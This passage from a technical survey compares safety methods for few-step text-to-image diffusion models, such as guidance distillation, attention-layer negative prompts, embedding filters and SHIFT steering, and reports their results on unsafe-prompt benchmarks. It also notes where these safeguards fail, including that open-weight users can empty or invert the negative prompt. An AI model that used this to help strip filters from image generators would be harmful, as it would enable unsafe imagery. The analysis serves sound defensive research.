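| Simple and Fast Distillation | 2 | 4 | 42.9 | 0.24 |
| Simple and Fast Distillation | 4 | 8 | 24.2 | 0.28 |
| Simple and Fast Distillation | 5 | 10 | 23.5 | 0.29 |

With eight passes, keeping guidance outside the weights gives a better FID than distilling it in, but a worse CLIP score. With four passes, it is much worse on both measures. The four-step student follows its prompts slightly less well than the undistilled model does at four steps, even though the method is meant to keep text in control of the image. The approach looks usable at four or five steps but poor at two.

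### Dividing out the built-in scale

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Target-Driven Distillation*, kept guidance in the training and corrected for it at sampling time. They used consistency distillation to train an SDXL LoRA intended for sampling in four to eight steps, with the teacher's guidance scale fixed at 4.5 (3.5 in their convention). In 20% of the training examples, they used the empty prompt and the teacher's unguided prediction. The student therefore learns to return the teacher's prediction at the fixed guidance scale for a text prompt and the teacher's unguided prediction for the empty prompt.

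That makes the built-in scale removable. Write ω_b for the built-in scale, ω for the scale the user wants, and ε̂ for the result of ordinary CFG on the student at ω. In the convention where 1 means no extrapolation, their correction is

ε_ω ≈ [ε̂ + (ω_b − 1) · ε(∅)] / ω_b

If E is the teacher's prediction for the empty prompt and D is the change that the user's prompt makes to it, the student returns E for the empty prompt and E + ω_b · D for the user's prompt. CFG on the student at scale ω therefore gives E + ω · ω_b · D. The correction adds (ω_b − 1) · E and divides by ω_b, which leaves E + ω · D, the teacher's own CFG result at ω. This is equivalent to running the student at an external scale of ω / ω_b.

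The published derivation covers only the empty prompt. If a user replaces the empty prompt with a negative prompt throughout the formula, the external scale is still ω / ω_b. When the wanted scale equals the built-in one, the external scale is 1 and the negative prompt cancels. When the wanted scale is lower, the negative prompt gets a positive weight and pulls the image toward what it describes. The algebra works if ε̂ uses the negative prompt and the added term keeps the empty one, but this takes three passes per step. In the beach example, with built-in and wanted scales both at 4, the three-pass version gives 4 for beach and −1 for nudity, exactly as on the undistilled model. The simple substitution, which takes two passes, gives 4 and 2, as if there were no negative prompt.

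This assumes that the student imitates its teacher accurately. Including empty prompts in training helps, and in an ablation at an external scale of 3 it stabilised image quality and reduced artefacts. The adjustable student also showed no loss of quality, with a four-step FID of 17.3 against 18.4 for an LCM. Wang, Guo and colleagues then applied the correction to two other consistency-distilled students, with built-in scales of about 9 and 5.5. They report richer images but support this only with samples. The correction doesn't solve every problem of guiding in long steps. They found that strong guidance pushes the latent far from its expected distribution after the first step, so they also clip the latent's extreme values.

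### A separate guide network

*Plug-and-Play Diffusion Distillation* (Hsiao, Khodadadeh and colleagues, 2024) puts the distilled guidance in a second, smaller network. This guide network takes the guidance scale as input and adds its feature maps to the second half of the main network, a frozen Stable Diffusion 1.5. It is trained to match the frozen model's two-pass CFG result at scales drawn at random between 3 and 10.

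The guide model comes in two versions. The full guide has 361 million parameters and reduces the computation per step to about 67% of ordinary CFG. The tiny guide has 8 million parameters, about 1% of the main model's, and reduces it to 51%. The tiny guide takes only the guidance scale, the noise level and the prompt as input, not the image. Both guides also worked without retraining on versions of the main model fine-tuned for watercolour, cartoon and realistic styles.

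Making the guidance scale adjustable hurt image quality when sampling took only eight steps. At a scale of 9, the adjustable tiny guide reached an FID of 19.7 with 50 steps but 36.2 with eight. A tiny guide trained only for that scale reached 24.0 with eight steps. Meng and colleagues had found almost no loss in quality from an adjustable scale, but they retrained the whole network, which has far more capacity than the tiny guide.

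For safety, the main benefit is that the original model remains intact. An operator can detach the guide and run CFG with a negative prompt, using the full compute that CFG requires. With the guide attached, the user can change the strength of guidance but can't supply a negative prompt, because the guide was trained to push away only from the empty prompt. Hsu and Balestriero, in *Post-Hoc Guidance for Consistency Models by Joint Flow Distribution Learning*, also add guidance to an already trained model, in their case a consistency model, without a separate diffusion model as teacher.

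### Guidance does much of the work in distillation

*Decoupled DMD* (2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, gives a reason to doubt that developers can leave guidance out without a significant downside. It studies distribution matching distillation (DMD), which trains a student by comparing two networks' predictions. The student generates an image, the training procedure adds noise to it, and both networks predict from the noisy image. One network, T, is the frozen teacher. The other, F, keeps training on the student's outputs so that it tracks what the student currently produces. The difference between their predictions shows how to move the student's images towards the teacher's.

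In theory the teacher should make this prediction without CFG. In practice developers apply CFG at a scale α to the teacher alone, because the results are otherwise poor. The update to the student's image is then

T(∅) + α · [T(c) − T(∅)] − F(c)

which rearranges to

[T(c) − F(c)] + (α − 1) · [T(c) − T(∅)]

The first term is the distribution matching that gives the method its name. The second is pure CFG and doesn't involve F. The researchers trained students with both terms and with each alone to find out what each contributes.

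| Training signal | Result |
|---|---|
| Both terms | Stable training and the best final images |
| CFG term only | Good few-step images at first, similar in content to those from both terms, then oversaturation, noise and collapse |
| Distribution matching only | Fairly reasonable images at four steps, but a large gap in quality to the CFG term alone |

*Decoupled DMD* concludes that CFG drives the conversion to few steps, and that distribution matching mainly keeps training stable. A simple penalty that held each image's mean and variance near those of real images also kept training stable, though the images were worse.

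The proposed explanation is that an ordinary model can't skip to a finished image because it can't determine how its early, ambiguous predictions will be resolved. CFG resolves them in a consistent direction, so a student that has learned this pattern can skip the intermediate steps. The researchers call this a strong assumption. But in a further experiment, applying the CFG term only at the highest noise levels mainly improved composition and broad areas of colour, which shows that it affects more than surface detail.

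For a DMD student, distilling at scale 1 means setting α to 1, which removes the CFG term and gives the weakest of the three configurations. Other methods may not lose as much quality. Zhou and colleagues did not distill guidance into their students, which still produced competitive images at four steps because CFG was applied at sampling time. The three DMD configurations don't include the relevant comparison, a student trained on distribution matching alone and then sampled with CFG. Adversarial training also seems less dependent on guidance, since the ADD student trained with only a discriminator had nearly the same FID as the one that also had a teacher.

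Target-Driven Distillation fits the DMD finding better because it keeps guidance in training and removes it afterwards, but its formula may not transfer. A DMD student learns from the two networks' evaluation of its images, and no target ties each of its predictions to the teacher's guided one. Dividing by α would therefore correct for a factor that the student's outputs don't contain. A developer could instead replace the empty prompt in the CFG term with a list of unsafe terms, but training would then build that negative prompt into the student's weights too.

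## The case for applying negative prompts inside attention layers

An operator who downloads a few-step model cannot change how it was distilled, and a second full pass through a one-step model only produces a second finished image. But the operator can apply the negative prompt earlier, in the attention layers, where the text influences the image and both prompts can act on the same partly formed image. Four methods subtract the negative prompt at this point, and none requires retraining.

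### Two prompts, one set of image features

Diffusion networks divide the latent into patches and represent each patch, and each word or word fragment of the prompt, as a vector called a token. In an attention layer, the image tokens supply queries Q, and the text tokens supply keys K and values V:

Z = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d) · V

Here d is the length of each key. The softmax turns a patch's matches with the keys into weights that sum to 1, so the patch receives a weighted average of the text values. Attention-space methods compute this output twice from the same queries, once for the user's prompt (Z⁺) and once for the negative prompt (Z⁻), and pass a combination of the two to the next layer.

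SDXL and other models with the older U-Net architecture use separate cross-attention layers to bring information from the prompt into the image. FLUX and SD3.5 use the multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT) architecture, which runs text and image tokens through attention together. In MM-DiT models, a patch's attention output also includes information from other patches, so subtracting the whole output can remove parts of the image itself.

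### Plain subtraction

Negative-Away Steer Attention (NASA), from Nguyen and colleagues, subtracts a scaled copy of the negative output:

Z_NASA = Z⁺ − α · Z⁻

The default α is between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on the model, and NASA adds 1.89% to the computation. In the removal test where CFG did poorly, NASA kept the unwanted feature out of 100% of FLUX.1 [schnell]'s four-step images, 99% of its one-step images, and 97% to 100% of the SDXL students' images. In a larger test with 30,000 prompt pairs, it lowered the CLIP similarity between one student's images and the negative prompts from 0.09 to 0.06, while similarity to the wanted prompts stayed at 0.36.

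The removal rates measure only whether the feature is absent, so a badly damaged picture can still count as a success. Pairs such as "A photo of a person" with "male" as the negative prompt are also easy, because the model can draw a woman.

The paper, originally titled *SNOOPI*, also applies NASA during distillation. Nguyen and colleagues started from SwiftBrush, a method for training one-step students that works much like DMD. They gave the teacher's CFG a negative prompt and fed the same prompt to the student through NASA, at a random strength between 0 and 1. With PixArt-α as the teacher, this raised the student's HPSv2 score from 30.34 to 30.61. Giving the negative prompt to the teacher alone lowered the score to 29.84, presumably because the student then had to imitate a correction without receiving the negative prompt that caused it.

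Training wasn't the main source of improvement for that student. Adding NASA to the original student only at sampling time gave 30.98, and using it in both training and sampling gave 31.09. For students of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, training with NASA helped more, adding 0.43 and 0.49, while sampling with it added only 0.01 and 0.16. A student trained this way still accepts a negative prompt, unlike one whose teacher's unsafe terms end up fixed in its weights. But the negative prompts in training were phrases such as "bad photo" and "low quality", so the experiment doesn't show what effect unsafe terms would have.

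### Limiting the push

*Normalized Attention Guidance* attributes NASA's failures to attention outputs that drift outside the range the network normally handles. NAG, the method it proposes, extrapolates as CFG does, then restrains the result in two ways:

1. Extrapolate: Z̃ = Z⁺ + φ · (Z⁺ − Z⁻)
2. Limit the size: Ẑ = Z̃ · min(R, τ) / R, where R = ‖Z̃‖₁ / ‖Z⁺‖₁
3. Blend back: Z_NAG = α · Ẑ + (1 − α) · Z⁺

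The L1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. NAG computes the ratio R separately for each token. For FLUX, the defaults are φ = 4, τ = 2.5 and α = 0.25.

The beach example shows the effect of the limit. Suppose one patch has Z⁺ = (1, 0.5) and Z⁻ = (0.5, 1), where the first component represents beach scenery and the second represents nudity. The negative output Z⁻ contains some beach scenery because both prompts act on the same image.

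| Method | Beach | Nudity | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| NASA, α = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| NASA, α = 2 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| NAG, φ = 4, extrapolation only | 3 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| NAG, φ = 4, after the limit | 2.5 | −1.25 | 3.75 |
| NAG, φ = 4, after blending | 1.38 | 0.06 | 1.44 |
| NAG, φ = 20, blending but no limit | 3.5 | −2 | 5.5 |
| NAG, φ = 20, all three steps | 1.25 | −0.06 | 1.31 |

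NASA loses the beach when it removes the nudity, but NAG keeps the beach. NAG's limit on the norm also lets it work at high scales. At φ = 20, the norm is 1.3 with the limit and would be 5.5 without it. The final norm can never exceed ατ + 1 − α times the original, which is 1.375 times at the FLUX defaults.

The same limit also caps how much NAG can remove. In this example, no value of φ brings nudity below about −0.09. An operator who wants to remove more has to raise τ and α, which weakens the protection against damaged images.

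In the main experiment, seven models generated images from 5,000 COCO captions, with and without NAG. CLIP scores here are on a scale of 0 to 100. ImageReward is a model trained to predict human ratings.

| Model | Steps | CLIP score | FID | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NitroSD-Realism | 1 | 31.8 → 32.4 | 26.21 → 23.98 | 0.847 → 0.948 |
| SANA-Sprint | 2 | 31.4 → 31.9 | 30.29 → 28.31 | 1.008 → 1.075 |
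| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 4 | 31.4 → 32.0 | 25.47 → 24.46 | 1.029 → 1.099 |
| SDXL-DMD2 | 4 | 31.6 → 32.2 | 24.79 → 23.32 | 0.876 → 0.960 |
| SD3.5 Large Turbo | 8 | 31.4 → 31.8 | 29.97 → 29.81 | 0.944 → 1.118 |
| SDXL-Lightning | 8 | 31.1 → 31.8 | 27.01 → 24.99 | 0.730 → 0.842 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 25 | 30.9 → 31.5 | 31.04 → 28.11 | 1.066 → 1.166 |

Every score improved, which is good evidence that a negative prompt can influence few-step models without ruining the image. But the negative prompt was always "Low resolution, blurry", so the table measures image quality and doesn't show how often NAG removes something named in the negative prompt.

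Applying NAG in only the first of schnell's four steps gave almost the same scores as applying it in all four. Negative prompts in ordinary CFG take several steps to start working, so by acting within a single pass, NAG seems to avoid much of that delay, at least for overall quality.

The comparison of NAG with NASA on schnell consists of sample images, in which NASA produced unnatural textures and broken pictures even at a low scale. NASA worked on the U-Net models, but less well than NAG. On one-step NitroSD-Realism, NAG's FID was 23.98 and NASA's was 25.86. In a user study on four-step SDXL-DMD2 with sixteen prompt pairs, such as "A room with furniture" and "Bed", votes for NAG exceeded votes for NASA by 46 percentage points on fit to the prompts and 57 on looks.

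### Flipping the sign of the values

NASA and NAG use the same strength for every patch. Value Sign Flip (VSF), from Guo and Du, lets the strength depend on how closely a patch matches the negative prompt. It puts the keys of both prompts into a single softmax and reverses the sign of the negative prompt's values:

Z_VSF = softmax(Q · [K⁺, K⁻]ᵀ / √d) · [V⁺, −α · V⁻]

The square brackets mean joining the two sets end to end. This is equivalent to

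Z_VSF = W · Z⁺ − α · (1 − W) · Z⁻

where W is the share of the patch's attention that goes to the user's prompt. At α = 3.3, a patch that gives the negative prompt a tenth of its attention subtracts 0.33 · Z⁻, and a patch that gives it half subtracts 1.65 · Z⁻. The keys keep their sign because they locate the unwanted content. When Guo and Du flipped the whole text embedding, which changes the keys too, the negative prompt had almost no effect.

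In an MM-DiT model, the flipped values would also reach the text tokens, distorting the user's prompt and cancelling the negative prompt itself. VSF therefore keeps two copies of the negative prompt. One has normal values, attends to the image and itself, and carries the prompt to the next layer. The other has flipped values, and only image tokens can attend to it.

To test VSF, Guo and Du built NegGenBench, a set of 200 prompt pairs in which the negative prompt usually names an essential part of the subject, such as a bicycle's wheels. They generated two images per pair with SD3.5 Large Turbo. A vision-language model scored each image on whether it showed the subject (the positive score), whether it left out the unwanted part (the negative score), and how good it looked.

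| Method | Positive score | Negative score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 0.990 | 0.195 | 0.968 |
| NAG, default settings | 0.993 | 0.220 | 0.968 |
| NAG, stronger settings | 0.975 | 0.320 | 0.901 |
| NASA | 0.970 | 0.380 | 0.867 |
| VSF, quality settings | 0.980 | 0.420 | 0.986 |
| VSF, strong settings | 0.870 | 0.545 | 0.952 |
| CFG on an undistilled model, 28 steps | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.956 |

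NAG's default settings barely improve on having no negative prompt, as expected from its cap on removal. Its stronger settings (φ = 11, τ = 5 and α = 0.5) remove more but reduce quality. Guo and Du also tested a wide range of settings, with 287 runs for NAG, 66 for VSF and 10 for NASA. VSF's quality score stayed above 0.9 up to a negative score of about 0.6, while the quality scores of NAG and NASA fell to nearly 0.6 before their negative scores reached 0.5.

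The judge is only moderately reliable. It agreed with human labels on the negative score 85% of the time, and it scores damaged images too high. VSF was still well ahead when ten of the prompts, with two images each, were labeled by hand. It scored 0.55, against 0.25 for the stronger NAG and 0.15 for NASA. But VSF's strong settings failed to remove the unwanted part in nearly half of the images.

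### Removing only what the prompts don't share

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*, object that plain subtraction also removes content the user asked for. Their method splits Z⁻ into a part that points along Z⁺ and a part at right angles to it, and subtracts only the latter:

Z_new = Z⁺ − α · [Z⁻ − proj(Z⁻ onto Z⁺)]

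In the beach example, projecting (0.5, 1) onto (1, 0.5) gives (0.8, 0.4), which leaves (−0.3, 0.6) to subtract. At α = 2, the result is 1.6 for beach and −0.7 for nudity, whereas NASA gives 0 and −1.5 at the same scale.

The method computes this for each token and attention head, and only on the part of the output that comes from the text. It leaves what each patch takes from other patches unchanged. When Ko and colleagues applied the correction to both parts in one example, image quality collapsed. The negative prompt also has to use the positive prompt's image features. When the team computed separate features for the negative prompt, distortions in the shape of handbags and lampposts appeared.

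Their benchmark, DCS-Bench, has 200 prompts paired with objects that FLUX.1 [dev] tends to add without being asked, such as a bathtub for "A bathroom" or a stethoscope for "A doctor". A vision-language model judged whether the object was absent and rated prompt fit and image quality from 1 to 5. Its judgments of absence matched those of human annotators in 91% of 120 images.

| Method | Schnell: removed | Fit | Quality | Dev: removed | Fit | Quality |
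|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 24.5% | 4.76 | 4.48 | 14.4% | 4.69 | 4.73 |
| "Without X" in the prompt | 4.1% | 4.74 | 4.51 | 3.9% | 4.68 | 4.77 |
| CFG | 31.4% | 4.53 | 2.46 | 71.1% | 4.30 | 3.91 |
| NASA | 66.4% | 4.47 | 4.07 | 66.6% | 4.32 | 4.29 |
| NAG | 58.3% | 4.83 | 4.45 | 66.6% | 4.71 | 4.66 |
| VSF | 26.6% | 4.04 | 4.16 | 41.0% | 3.38 | 3.90 |
| Orthogonal Negative Guidance | 85.3% | 4.67 | 4.39 | 86.9% | 4.64 | 4.63 |
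| Generate, then edit with Qwen-Image-Edit | 71.6% | 4.61 | 4.55 | 71.8% | 4.50 | 4.72 |

Schnell ran with four steps and dev with 28. CFG removes many objects from dev's images but lowers their quality somewhat, while on schnell it removes few objects and ruins the images. Orthogonal Negative Guidance works about equally well on both models, so strong removal of ordinary objects is possible with a four-step sampler. In a user study, 111 participants ticked every image that matched the prompt and lacked the object. Orthogonal Negative Guidance scored 71%, compared with 52% for Qwen-Image-Edit and 46% for NAG.

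### Conflicting results and costs

Each new method scores best on its own developers' benchmark, and some results for rival methods conflict across tests. NASA removed everything targeted in schnell's images in the original test, produced broken images in NAG's comparison, and removed two-thirds of the targeted objects with a moderate loss of quality in DCS-Bench. Different code may explain the conflict. Guo and Du found no public code for NASA and wrote their own, which Ko and colleagues then used. An implementation that subtracts the whole MM-DiT output would do more damage than one that subtracts only the text's contribution.

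VSF, by contrast, leads on NegGenBench but barely beats no guidance on schnell in DCS-Bench. Guo and Du found that schnell needed an extra step that amplifies the negative prompt's embedding before it enters the network. With that step, VSF raised schnell's negative score on NegGenBench from 0.22 to 0.41. Ko and colleagues say they followed the official implementation but don't mention this step, so their DCS-Bench figures may understate how well VSF works.

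These methods also add more running time on current models than NASA's 1.89% suggests. On FLUX.1 [dev], Ko and colleagues measured 25.6 seconds per image without a negative prompt, 29.5 with VSF, 45.0 with NAG, 46.7 with their own method and 47.9 with NASA. CFG took 50.4 seconds, so three of the four methods save little time compared with a second pass on FLUX, and the reason to use them there is control. The saving is larger on other models. *Normalized Attention Guidance* reports that NAG adds 43% to the time for each step of SD3.5 Large, while CFG adds 95%. Restricting NAG to the first of schnell's four steps cuts its overhead from 78% of the running time to 40%.

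### From bathtubs to unsafe requests

*Normalized Attention Guidance*, Guo and Du, and Ko and colleagues all give safety or moderation as a reason for wanting negative prompts. None of the papers that present the four methods tests them on I2P, Ring-A-Bell or any other set of unsafe prompts, and there appears to be no such test elsewhere. The targets in DCS-Bench are all ordinary objects and scenery, and NAG's user study with real users' prompts left out sensitive ones.

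The benchmarks also differ from unsafe requests in what the user wants. In DCS-Bench the prompt doesn't mention the unwanted object, and NegGenBench prompts sometimes hint that the part is missing, with words like "empty". Someone trying to get a nude image asks for nudity. In the extreme case, the user's prompt and the negative prompt produce the same attention output Z, and the formulas give:

| Method | Output when Z⁺ = Z⁻ = Z |
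|---|---|
| NASA, α = 0.25 | 0.75 · Z |
| NAG | Z, no correction |
| VSF, α = 3.3 | −1.15 · Z |
| Orthogonal Negative Guidance | Z, no correction |

NAG has no effect when the positive and negative outputs are equal, and Orthogonal Negative Guidance preserves whatever the user asked for, including nudity. Jain and colleagues found the same weakness in ordinary negative prompts. NAG can even strengthen the unwanted content if the user's prompt is more explicit than the negative one, because it extrapolates away from a weaker version of the same content. With Z⁺ = (1, 2) and Z⁻ = (0.5, 1), its default settings raise the nudity component from 2 to 2.75.

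VSF is the exception in this calculation because a patch that matches both prompts equally gives half its attention to the flipped values. Guo and Du have some evidence for this from making abstract art with the same object in both prompts. A car, for example, came out half-cancelled and abstract but still present. Whether a half-cancelled nude would count as safe depends on the detector and the operator's rules.

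Real prompts fall between these cases. Attention-layer methods should do best when an innocent prompt such as "a woman on a beach" leads to nudity, because the prompt didn't request the unwanted content, as in DCS-Bench. I2P has many prompts that aren't explicit, so a good result on it would be weaker evidence than one on NSFW-1k. A hidden negative prompt for safety would also need to cover many terms. Ko and colleagues show that their method can handle several in one prompt, such as "stethoscope" and "man", but Safe Latent Diffusion's list has twenty terms.

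The safeguard also depends on who writes the negative prompt. A hosted service can prevent users from changing it, but someone running open weights can leave it empty or enter "clothes" to steer images toward nudity. *Normalized Attention Guidance* warns that finer control over images also helps malicious users, and recommends work on detectors that check the output.

The closest safety test of a method that acts inside the attention layers is in *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), which uses I2P and adversarial prompts. The method steers attention with directions learned in advance from unsafe concepts instead of a negative prompt, and it runs FLUX.1 [dev] for 28 steps. Its results therefore don't show whether a negative prompt would work or whether four steps are enough. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) tests a four-step model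 on 79 Ring-A-Bell and 400 MMA-Diffusion prompts, but its correction acts on the velocity and uses a nudity classifier.

Nobody yet has figures for NAG or Orthogonal Negative Guidance with "nudity" as the negative prompt. Ziv and Sharif's setup would suit that experiment, though the defences they compare change the model's weights. They run four-step models on NSFW-1k and check the images with two nudity detectors. They also generate five images per prompt and count the prompt as unsafe if a detector flags any of them. This measure matters for negative prompts because, if failures were independent, a method that removes an object 85% of the time would still leave it in at least one of the five images for 56% of prompts.

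## The case for steering text embeddings, hidden states or velocities

Applying a negative prompt inside the attention layers still requires processing a second prompt. Other safeguards avoid this by representing an unsafe concept, such as nudity, as a direction and pushing the text embedding, the network's hidden states or the velocity away from it. Some prepare the direction in advance, and others compute it from a classifier during sampling. None of them relies on CFG, so baked-in guidance doesn't prevent their use, and safeguards could in principle still be applied during sampling even in a four-step model.

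### Filtering the prompt's embedding

The text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token before sampling begins. Correcting those vectors affects every sampling step, however few there are.

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, start from a list of unsafe phrases such as "Pornography". The embeddings of these phrases are the columns of a matrix C, and all their combinations make up an unsafe subspace. The matrix P_C = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ projects onto that subspace, so multiplying by (I − P_C) removes whatever lies inside it. SAFREE then takes three steps:

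1. Find the trigger tokens. It leaves out each token in turn, averages the rest, and measures how far the average lies from the unsafe subspace. A token is a trigger if leaving it out gives a distance more than 1% above the average for the other tokens.
2. Replace each trigger's embedding p with P_I(I − P_C)p. The second projection, P_I, keeps the result within the space spanned by the prompt's own embeddings.
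3. Use the filtered embedding for the first 10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p_proj)) steps, rounded, where the cosine compares the original prompt with its projection.

In the beach example, if nudity were the whole unsafe subspace, a trigger token at (1, 0.5) would move to about (1, 0). The rule for how many steps to filter always gives between five and nine, so the filter covers every step of a four-step run, but the warm-up in Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) would last longer than the run itself.

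SAFREE worked fairly well on the models it was built for. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it cut the unsafe rate from 83% to 11% on Ring-A-Bell and from 96% to 59% on MMA-Diffusion. It mostly fails on FLUX. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* tested it on FLUX.1-lite-8B, a smaller version of FLUX, with eight steps, and the Ring-A-Bell nudity rate was still 65%. SAFREE's lead author, Jaehong Yoon, also co-wrote this later paper, so rivalry doesn't explain the poor result. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that SAFREE raised the share of unsafe images from 25% to 30% on FLUX.1 [dev], though it lowered the share from 46% to 37% on SD3.5 Large.

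The text encoder explains this better than the number of steps does. SAFREE lowered the Ring-A-Bell rate from 71% to 57% on a four-step student of FLUX.1-lite-8B, a slightly better result than with eight steps. Older models encode prompts with CLIP, which places nudity-related prompts close together. FLUX takes its token embeddings from T5, a language model, where the same prompts are much more scattered because T5 spreads a word's meaning over its neighbours. SD3.5 takes token embeddings from both T5 and CLIP, which may be why SAFREE still helps there.

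In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) judge a prompt's safety from a single vector, the embedding of the end-of-sequence token, which summarises the whole prompt. They trained a small three-layer network on about 16,000 of these embeddings to give each prompt a safety score between 0 and 1. Prompts that score above 0.5 go to the image model unchanged. For the others, a search tries dropping different sets of tokens until the score reaches 0.8, while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original embedding. For FLUX.1, they retrained the scorer on T5 embeddings, so they didn't have to find one unsafe subspace in T5.

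The reported attack success rate on FLUX.1 fell from 64.6% to 6.4% on I2P's sexual prompts and from 96.4% to 0.4% on Ring-A-Bell's, but the before and after figures probably measure different things. Qi and colleagues measure filters by the share of unsafe prompts that get past them, and on Stable Diffusion 1.4 SafeGuider's success rate of 5.48% equals the share of prompts that its scorer let through. The 6.4% would then describe the scorer, while the 64.6% describes the unprotected model's images. Safety depends on the images that the rewritten prompts produce, and there the result is much more modest: on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafeGuider removed 83% of nudity detections on I2P and 82% on Ring-A-Bell. An operator willing to refuse requests could use the scorer alone, which blocked about 95% of the same I2P prompts.

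SafeGuider finishes before sampling starts, so it works the same way however many steps the model takes, but its running time doesn't shrink when there are fewer steps. In a test where Stable Diffusion needed 65 seconds per image, SafeGuider added about 12 seconds, almost all of it for the search. The scorer alone added 0.04 seconds. On a model that generates an image in a second or two, the search could take longer than generating the image.

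### Updating the embedding during sampling

SAFREE and SafeGuider choose their corrections without looking at the image. Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG), which Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, uses the image as it forms. At each step STG estimates the finished picture from the current latent, scores that estimate for safety, and adjusts the embedding c to raise the score:

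c ← c + ρ · ∇_c r(x̄), where x̄ = z − t · v(z, c, t)

Here r is a safety score, such as one from NudeNet, and ρ sets the size of the update. The sampler then runs the network again with the new embedding. This is reward guidance applied to the prompt instead of the latent. It is slow because the gradient has to pass back through the image network to reach the embedding. On FLUX.1-lite-8B with eight steps, generating an image took 3.2 seconds with STG and 0.9 seconds without it.

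STG can make four updates in four steps, but they achieve very little. On the four-step student, it lowered the unsafe rate on Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts only from 71% to 67%, and on its violence prompts from 81% to 76%. With eight steps on FLUX.1-lite-8B, it lowered the violence rate from 82% to 49% but didn't lower the nudity rate. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* attributes the nudity result to STG skipping the update when NudeNet finds nothing in the estimated picture. Early estimates tend to be blurry, so NudeNet may find nothing until most of the image is settled. By then, a four-step run has at most one or two steps left for updates, far fewer than a 50-step run.

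### SHIFT

*SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) steers hidden states inside the image network. In FLUX's first 19 blocks, text and image tokens have separate hidden states and exchange information through attention. *SHIFT* changes the text tokens' hidden states as they leave each of these blocks.

To build a direction for nudity, Konovalova and colleagues wrote 135 plain prompts, such as "a girl on a beach", and paired each with a copy that ends in "nudity". They ran both versions from the same random seed and recorded the hidden states X. For each block ℓ and token position j, the direction is the average difference between the two versions, scaled to length 1:

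Δ_ℓj = average over pairs of (X_with − X_without), and v_ℓj = Δ_ℓj / ‖Δ_ℓj‖

During sampling, SHIFT subtracts this direction from the hidden state and then restores the state's original length:

X_new = X − α · v_ℓj

The strength α adapts to the prompt. It is the product α = γ · c · η of three numbers:

- γ is a base strength that the operator sets, 225 or 250 in the main tests.
- c is the relevance gate, the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the prompt and of the word "nudity". SHIFT sets negative values to 0 and caps the rest at 0.15.
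- η is p / (1 − p), capped at 20, where p is a linear classifier's estimate of the probability that the hidden states contain the concept. Koulischer and colleagues use the same ratio to scale negative prompts.

With γ at 225 and p at 0.5, the strength is about 8.6 for the median I2P prompt (c = 0.038) and about 34 for a prompt that reaches the cap. An unrelated prompt, with a cosine of zero or less, gets no correction in these blocks. SHIFT also makes a smaller change to the single CLIP vector that FLUX uses as a summary of the prompt.

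Konovalova and colleagues compute the direction only at the first denoising step and use it for the whole run. They tested this on FLUX.1 [schnell] by erasing the cartoon dog Snoopy and using the CLIP score to measure how well the images still matched his name. The score was 28.0 without steering and fell to 18.7 with the shared direction. Computing a separate direction for each step gave the same result. Steering only the first two of the four steps gave 18.8, but steering only the last two gave 26.5. The text tokens have little influence by the end. In an analysis of schnell that the paper cites, text features account for 90% of the measured influence on the output at the first step and 5% at the last. SHIFT can therefore act in the early steps, when steering a few-step model has the most effect, whereas an ordinary negative prompt works only after the unwanted object has appeared.

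The main test ran schnell for four steps on every I2P prompt and counted NudeNet's detections.

| Method on FLUX.1 [schnell] | All detections | Breasts and genitals only | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 612 | 200 | 31.63 | 31.59 |
| Concept Ablation, the best fine-tuned baseline | 342 | 108 | 31.81 | 31.25 |
| SHIFT, γ = 225 | 124 | 41 | 31.80 | 31.51 |
| SHIFT, γ = 250 | 105 | 34 | 31.91 | 31.50 |

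The full count includes harmless categories (bare feet, armpits and bellies), but counting only breasts and genitals gives nearly the same reduction, from 200 to 34. Image quality on ordinary captions hardly changed. The method also works on other models. Nudity detections on SD3.5 fell from 267 to 29, and directions computed on schnell also worked on FLUX.1 [dev].

On I2P, at least, the gate does more than filter keywords. Only one prompt in the set contains the word "nudity", and a broad list of 133 related patterns matches just 72. On FLUX.1 [dev], detections fell by about 90% on those 72 prompts and by 73% on the rest. SHIFT has no published results on a more explicit set like NSFW-1k.

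SHIFT can also suppress several concepts at once by adding their directions together, each with its own gate. With seven I2P categories combined, the share of inappropriate images from schnell fell from 40.6% to 14.0%, compared with 33.7% for EraseAnything, which changes the model's weights. Sexual prompts remained the hardest, at 20.8%. An image counted as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. With Q16 alone, the rate for prompts in a single category was 23.5% before steering and 6.5% after, so NudeNet, which also flags feet and armpits, probably accounts for a good part of both headline figures.

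The directions for the unsafe categories are almost parallel, with an average cosine of 0.89, so adding them moves the hidden states mostly along one general "unsafe" axis. This helps explain why combining them doesn't wreck the images, but it also means an operator who wants to block gore and allow artistic nudity may find the two hard to separate.

### Sparse autoencoders

SHIFT needs a new set of prompt pairs for every concept. A sparse autoencoder can avoid this. This network learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each hidden state from only a few of them. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable concept.

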